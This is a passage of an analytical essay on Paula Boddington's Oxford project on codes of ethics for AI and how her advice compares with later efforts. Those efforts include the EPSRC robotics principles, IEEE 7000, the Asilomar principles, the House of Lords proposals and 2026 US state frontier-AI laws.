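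Most of her evidence about harm comes from outside AI, because there wasn't much experience with AI codes in 2017. Some of it now looks weaker than it did then. She draws several times on Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners and many of the guards turned cruel. She cites his account of it for the claim that people behave worse on the night shift, when their seniors aren't around. Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and hadn't told them that they were subjects too. People may well behave worse without supervision, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this because the guards were partly following instructions.

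### Her advice

In her last chapter, Boddington says an organisation should have a real commitment behind its code and admit which problems are too big for it to solve alone. She suggests making one person responsible for remembering how the organisation's thinking has changed. In her field, people tend to draw a "line in the sand" that they later cross in small steps. Thirty years before she wrote, the consensus in Britain was that nobody would even consider letting parents choose an embryo's sex for social reasons, but by 2004 people were considering it.

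She wants organisations to publish as much as they can about who sits on their ethics boards, how those members are recruited and how the boards operate, so that the people running the technology are open even if the technology itself is opaque. She thinks a code should include procedures for revising it and for whistleblowers, although she would prefer communication good enough that few people need to blow the whistle.

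She also wants codes to be specific. A promise to produce "benefit for all" has no effect until someone turns it into steps an engineer can carry out, so she proposes writing codes at several levels of detail. She finds the Asilomar AI Principles too general, partly for this reason. She told Lofthouse that she much preferred the IEEE's practical work on design to merely aspirational statements.

One popular response to the problem is to rely on researchers' good judgement when the rules don't cover a case. The Association of Internet Researchers recommends this, borrowing Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. Boddington is sceptical because Aristotle thought that few people had such wisdom and that they acquired it over years in a stable society, while AI developers mostly work in the opposite conditions.

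Her most detailed advice is about who should take part. She wants a mix of opinions, personalities and ranks, with lawyers, economists and social scientists alongside the engineers. She also wants some people who are indifferent to technology and so less likely to be dazzled by it. In support, she cites a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who reported that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals.

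This is weaker support than it sounds. Davey describes the finding as a comparison between people with very high IQs and a diverse group with lower ones, but Hong and Page didn't study people. They proved a theorem and ran a simulation that used simple search rules to look for the highest number on a ring of random numbers. Three years before the book came out, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was trivial and that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of the best performers did better when the problem was less random. Most real problems have some structure, and writing a code presumably does too.

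Boddington has a better argument in her example of a hospital that introduces robots to help feed patients and take them to the toilet. Some patients would prefer a robot's help with the toilet, for privacy. But healthcare assistants pick up useful information about patients while doing this work, and because their status is low, they may have no say in ward meetings. A committee of engineers and consultants could easily approve the robots without learning that the ward would lose this information. The assistants belong on the committee because they know something the others don't, and this holds whether or not one accepts the argument about random numbers on a ring.

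She addresses her advice mainly to organisations that already want a code. It leaves out organisations that don't want one and people who belong to no organisation, which is a large gap.

### Whether a code changes decisions

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They told some participants, but not the control group, to consider the ACM's code of ethics. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

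With 168 people, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and answers about imaginary cases may differ from what people do at work. They also tested only what happens when somebody points a developer to a code, with no employer, training or penalty behind it. The result fits Boddington's earlier prediction that a code without such backing would achieve very little, and it suggests that publishing a code is not enough. The study did not test whether a code with the backing she recommends would do better.

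Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI development lacks four things that make ethical principles work in medicine: common aims and a duty to put the client's interests first, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

Mittelstadt and Boddington agree about accountability and about how hard it is to put principles into practice, but they differ over the main problem. For Boddington it is control, so better tools for explaining models would remove much of the difficulty. Mittelstadt's first point would hold even if every model were perfectly transparent. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, but a developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its product affects.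 For example, a developer may understand exactly why a program recommends expensive loans to poor customers but have a manager who is happy with the results.

Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, much as the state licenses doctors. Licensing would give a code a known set of members and a body that can expel them, both of which Boddington found missing. It would also require a legislature to act before AI could have a professional code.

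## The project among AI ethics codes, from 2011 to 2026

Many others were already writing codes while the Oxford team studied how to write one. The project's University of Oxford website listed work by companies, governments, professional bodies and research funders, and Boddington contributed to two of these efforts.

### The EPSRC Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two UK research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics. Engineers, lawyers, social scientists and others there drew up five rules, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues later reprinted them in a journal article, *Principles of Robotics* (2016).

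The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm people and must obey them. It thought rules should apply to people instead, since people design and use robots and only people can be responsible for them. It therefore wrote its own rules for designers, builders and users. Under these rules, nobody should design a robot solely or mainly as a weapon, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, and be as safe and secure as other products. Makers shouldn't use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. It should also be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps through a public register like the one for cars.

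The rules were "not intended as hard-and-fast laws", and although the EPSRC funds research, nothing in the text made compliance a condition of a grant. But British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, did incorporate them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, noted that the guide lists even unintentional deception as a hazard.

Boddington spoke about the rules at a workshop in Sheffield in April 2016 and developed her talk into a paper with FLI's support. In *EPSRC principles of robotics* (Boddington, 2017), she argued that safety is a very modest promise, because consumer law already requires it. She also thought that nobody can tell whether a robot is safe without knowing exactly what its job is, and that this is hard to work out in a hospital.

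Her example is a robot that helps elderly patients drink. Dehydration is a serious problem on hospital wards, partly because patients struggle to reach their drinks. But even a robot that works perfectly, never spilling anything, scalding anyone or giving a patient too much, could make the ward less safe. Patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Patients who become incontinent in hospital rarely recover, so some will need specialist accommodation and will occupy a hospital bed until they get it. Others may fall on the way to the toilet.

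A human assistant who was equally good at getting patients to drink would cause some of the same trouble. But the assistant would probably also notice the wet sheets, help people to the toilet and tell a nurse, while the robot does only the part of the job that somebody thought to specify.

The same example shows her worry about responsibility. If robots can't be responsible, the assistant's former responsibilities must pass to someone else, and people may not notice that they need to. What used to look like carelessness may come to look like difficulty with a machine. Boddington therefore doubted that one could always identify a single responsible person. Boden and colleagues had partly anticipated this by allowing designers and users to share liability and treating the register mainly as a starting point for an injured person. But they didn't say where the maker's responsibility ends and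 the hospital's begins, and Boddington was right that this needed an answer.

### The IEEE's initiative and its standard

The IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, mainly for engineers. According to Kumar, Boddington served on its Ecosystem Mapping Committee and, for a time, on a subcommittee on lethal autonomous weapons. She also contributed to P7000, a working group drafting a standard for handling ethical concerns during system design. In an article for her department, Boddington called the initiative ambitious and listed other standards then in development, on algorithmic bias, transparency and personal data.

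The IEEE published the finished standard in 2021 as IEEE 7000. It sets out a process for design teams, not a list of things engineers must never build. The team studies where people will use the system, asks the people it will affect what they value, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can check. It then looks for design choices that reduce the risk of violating them, and keeps a record that others can inspect.

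With the drinking robot, for example, the designers following this process would talk to patients and healthcare assistants before building anything. Someone would probably point out that patients will need the toilet after drinking. "Preserve dignity" might then become a requirement that the robot alert staff a certain time after each drink, which is the kind of concrete step Boddington had asked for.

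The standard is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract. A company can follow the process and still rank its values badly. It is unclear how much of the final text came from Boddington, since many volunteers worked on it over about five years.

### How FLI drafted the Asilomar AI Principles

FLI produced its own statement of principles during the Oxford grant. In January 2017 it brought just over 100 people to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA.

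The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting of the Asilomar principles. The organisers read recent reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept only those with at least 90% support, which left 23 principles.

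If 100 people voted, eleven could block any principle. This favours wording that hardly anyone objects to, and Boddington warned that drafters sometimes reach consensus by choosing abstract words that hide disagreement. FLI's interviews with signatories suggest that this happened. Under one principle, "Capability Caution", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. Daniel Weld agreed, but he was bothered that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He thought that idea was a distraction from problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. Both men signed the principle, but they would probably have set very different priorities for research.

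The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles. Five are about research, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen are about ethics and values, such as privacy, human control, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five are about the longer term. They include placing strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

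The ninth principle is the closest to a code for researchers. It gives designers and builders of advanced AI "a responsibility and opportunity to shape" its moral implications. But FLI set up no body to hear complaints, and signatories face no penalty for ignoring the principles. About 5,720 people have signed, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers.

### Boddington's criticisms of the principles

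Nobody represented the Oxford grant at Asilomar, even though FLI also held a two-day workshop there for its grant recipients. Boddington explained that FLI invited principal investigators, which for Oxford meant Wooldridge. On the project's University of Oxford page, she attributed the absence to "reasons beyond my control" without elaborating. FLI therefore wrote its best-known document on AI ethics with nobody present from the study it had funded on how to write codes of ethics for AI.

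She discussed the principles at the end of her book instead. Her first complaint was about who wrote them. The participants were prominent people from several fields, but no process ensured that they represented those fields, and she estimated from the list of names that about 20% were women. The research principles also left out the public, although it is hard to say what "beneficial" AI is without asking the people it should benefit.

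Bill Hibbard, who had attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015, also regretted missing the meeting. He wrote in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that he or two of his co-authors could have argued for a strong principle on transparency if FLI had invited them.

Boddington's second complaint was that the principles rarely made anyone responsible for anything. One principle was that the prosperity AI creates should benefit all of humanity. She asked whose job it was to ensure this, and warned that governments might be left to deal with the redundancies and inequality that AI causes. She saw no obvious reason why private companies, which have duties to their shareholders, should owe a general benefit to everyone else. She thought a principle about companies whose products put people out of work would have been firmer, because in that case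 there is a definite loss and somebody who caused it.

She also objected that the principles treat AI as one thing, when most questions about values arise in a particular setting and are easier to answer there. Many of the principles would fit any technology equally well.

Some of her objections were about single words. "Humans should choose" whether to delegate decisions to AI could mean that everyone gets a choice, or that someone chooses for everyone else. She also observed that letting the enemy win is one way to follow the principle that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided.

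Boddington fully reworded only one principle, "Failure Transparency". FLI's version reads, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." She admired this as an ideal but wasn't sure it was technically achievable. In her version, developers should make it possible to find the causes of harm "as far as possible", and where it isn't possible, steps should follow to assign responsibility and compensate the victim. She also wanted full consideration of what counts as harm.

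Taken literally, FLI's version rules out the program that misses a tumour for reasons nobody can explain, along with most machine learning of the time. Boddington's version allows the hospital to use the program if someone compensates the patient, much as strict liability works in law. It requires less explanation but more redress, and is probably the better rule for the patient. But she doesn't specify who should take the steps it calls for, which is the fault she found in the principles on prosperity.

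FLI presented the principles only as a start. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Boddington acknowledged this, and noted that FLI's website also described them as open to interpretation and probably incomplete. Calling the principles a start is a reasonable reply to the charge of vagueness, since a statement of principles needn't be as exact as a code. It is a less convincing reply to the complaint about who took part, because a discussion document has considerable influence over what people discuss next.

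Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, made that complaint much more forcefully. They argued that invitation-only meetings of this kind let experts and industry set the agenda and leave the public to react. They also pointed out that when veterans of the 1975 conference met others at Asilomar 25 years later, the group concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and too many scientists had commercial interests.

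The 1975 recommendations were easier to enforce than FLI's because, within about a year, the US National Institutes of Health adopted them as guidelines for research it funded. A biologist who ignored them could lose a grant.

FLI's principles came closest to official status in California, where the state legislature passed a resolution supporting them in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". A second resolution, the State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), supported them as "guiding values".

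In September 2025, FLI went well beyond aspirational goals when it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable.

### The House of Lords proposal and the 84 guidelines

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a UK-wide AI code. Computer Weekly's *Ethics key to AI development, says Lords committee* reported that organisations developing AI would be able to sign up to it. The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists five suggested principles, most of them as general as FLI's. The first is that people should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.

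The Lords' fifth principle is stricter and would deny AI any autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The EPSRC principles had made an exception for national security, and FLI's principles had opposed only an arms race. Read literally, the Lords' principle would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, though a voluntary code would be unlikely to achieve that.

Wooldridge gave evidence at the first session of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 10 October 2017, with Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, according to the witness list in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The committee also heard from the IEEE's standards body and from Alan Winfield, one of the EPSRC authors. Boddington did not give oral evidence, but she may have sent written evidence, as anyone could.

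In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge lists the main points he wanted to make, which don't include a code of ethics. He opposed "knee-jerk legislation" on AI in general and thought it more useful to ask whether particular fields, such as health, insurance and finance, needed new laws. Boddington had made a similar point about codes. The committee still recommended a single code for every sector.

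Eight years later the UK still had no general AI law. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, who had sat on the 2017 committee, told the Lords that the country needed a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Hansard (2026).

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, covered 84 sets of guidelines, most of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant and who should act on it. With so many already published, Boddington would have added little by writing another. The three researchers bdeliberately looked for non-binding guidelines, so their count doesn't show how rare binding rules were.

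### Whether later codes used the project

There is no clear sign that later codes drew on the Oxford project. Neither the Asilomar principles nor the Lords' five principles include references, and statutes rarely cite philosophers. Any influence most likely came through Boddington's personal work on IEEE P7000, but she did that alongside other volunteers and before her book came out.

By 2024, the publisher's page for Boddington's book showed 106 citations and about 49,000 accesses. These are respectable figures for a short academic book, but they measure scholarly attention and don't show whether people drafting ethics codes used it.

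Some of her recommendations have since become law, including whistleblower protection and more openness about how companies make decisions. Many other people were recommending the same things, so this is only weak evidence that she influenced the laws.

### Codes and laws in late 2026

AI researchers now have codes of their own. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, adapted its members' code from the ACM's, which the ACM had revised in 2018 to require extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning. If computing professionals can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. This helps solve Boddington's problem of how to hold people responsible for systems they don't fully control, because it makes the lack of control a reason for extra duties. Both societies can discipline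 members, but as with the IEEE, a developer can leave and keep working.

The big research conferences have more leverage over researchers. ICLR, one of the largest, requires everyone who submits a paper to read its code of ethics and agree to follow it. NeurIPS, another, warned authors in 2020 that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. Reviewers can now refer a doubtful paper to ethics specialists. McNamara and colleagues found that showing developers a code made no difference, but nothing was at stake in their experiment, whereas a young researcher can miss out on a job because of a rejected paper.

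This gives conferences the kind of sanction that the EPSRC rules and the Asilomar principles lacked. But it applies only to work that people want to publish there, and usually after they have finished it, so it doesn't cover research that a company keeps secret.

State laws in the US now cover some of those companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow the framework it wrote.

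New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised, while outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company discloses under the other two laws.

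These laws are enforceable, but they are much narrower than a code of ethics. California's law covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A program that misses one patient's tumour falls far below that threshold. The duties also fall on companies, so the California law gives individual researchers some protection but no new professional obligations. The self-taught programmer in the basement, whom Boddington worried about in 2017, is still not covered, because that person submits no conference papers and earns less than $500 million a year.
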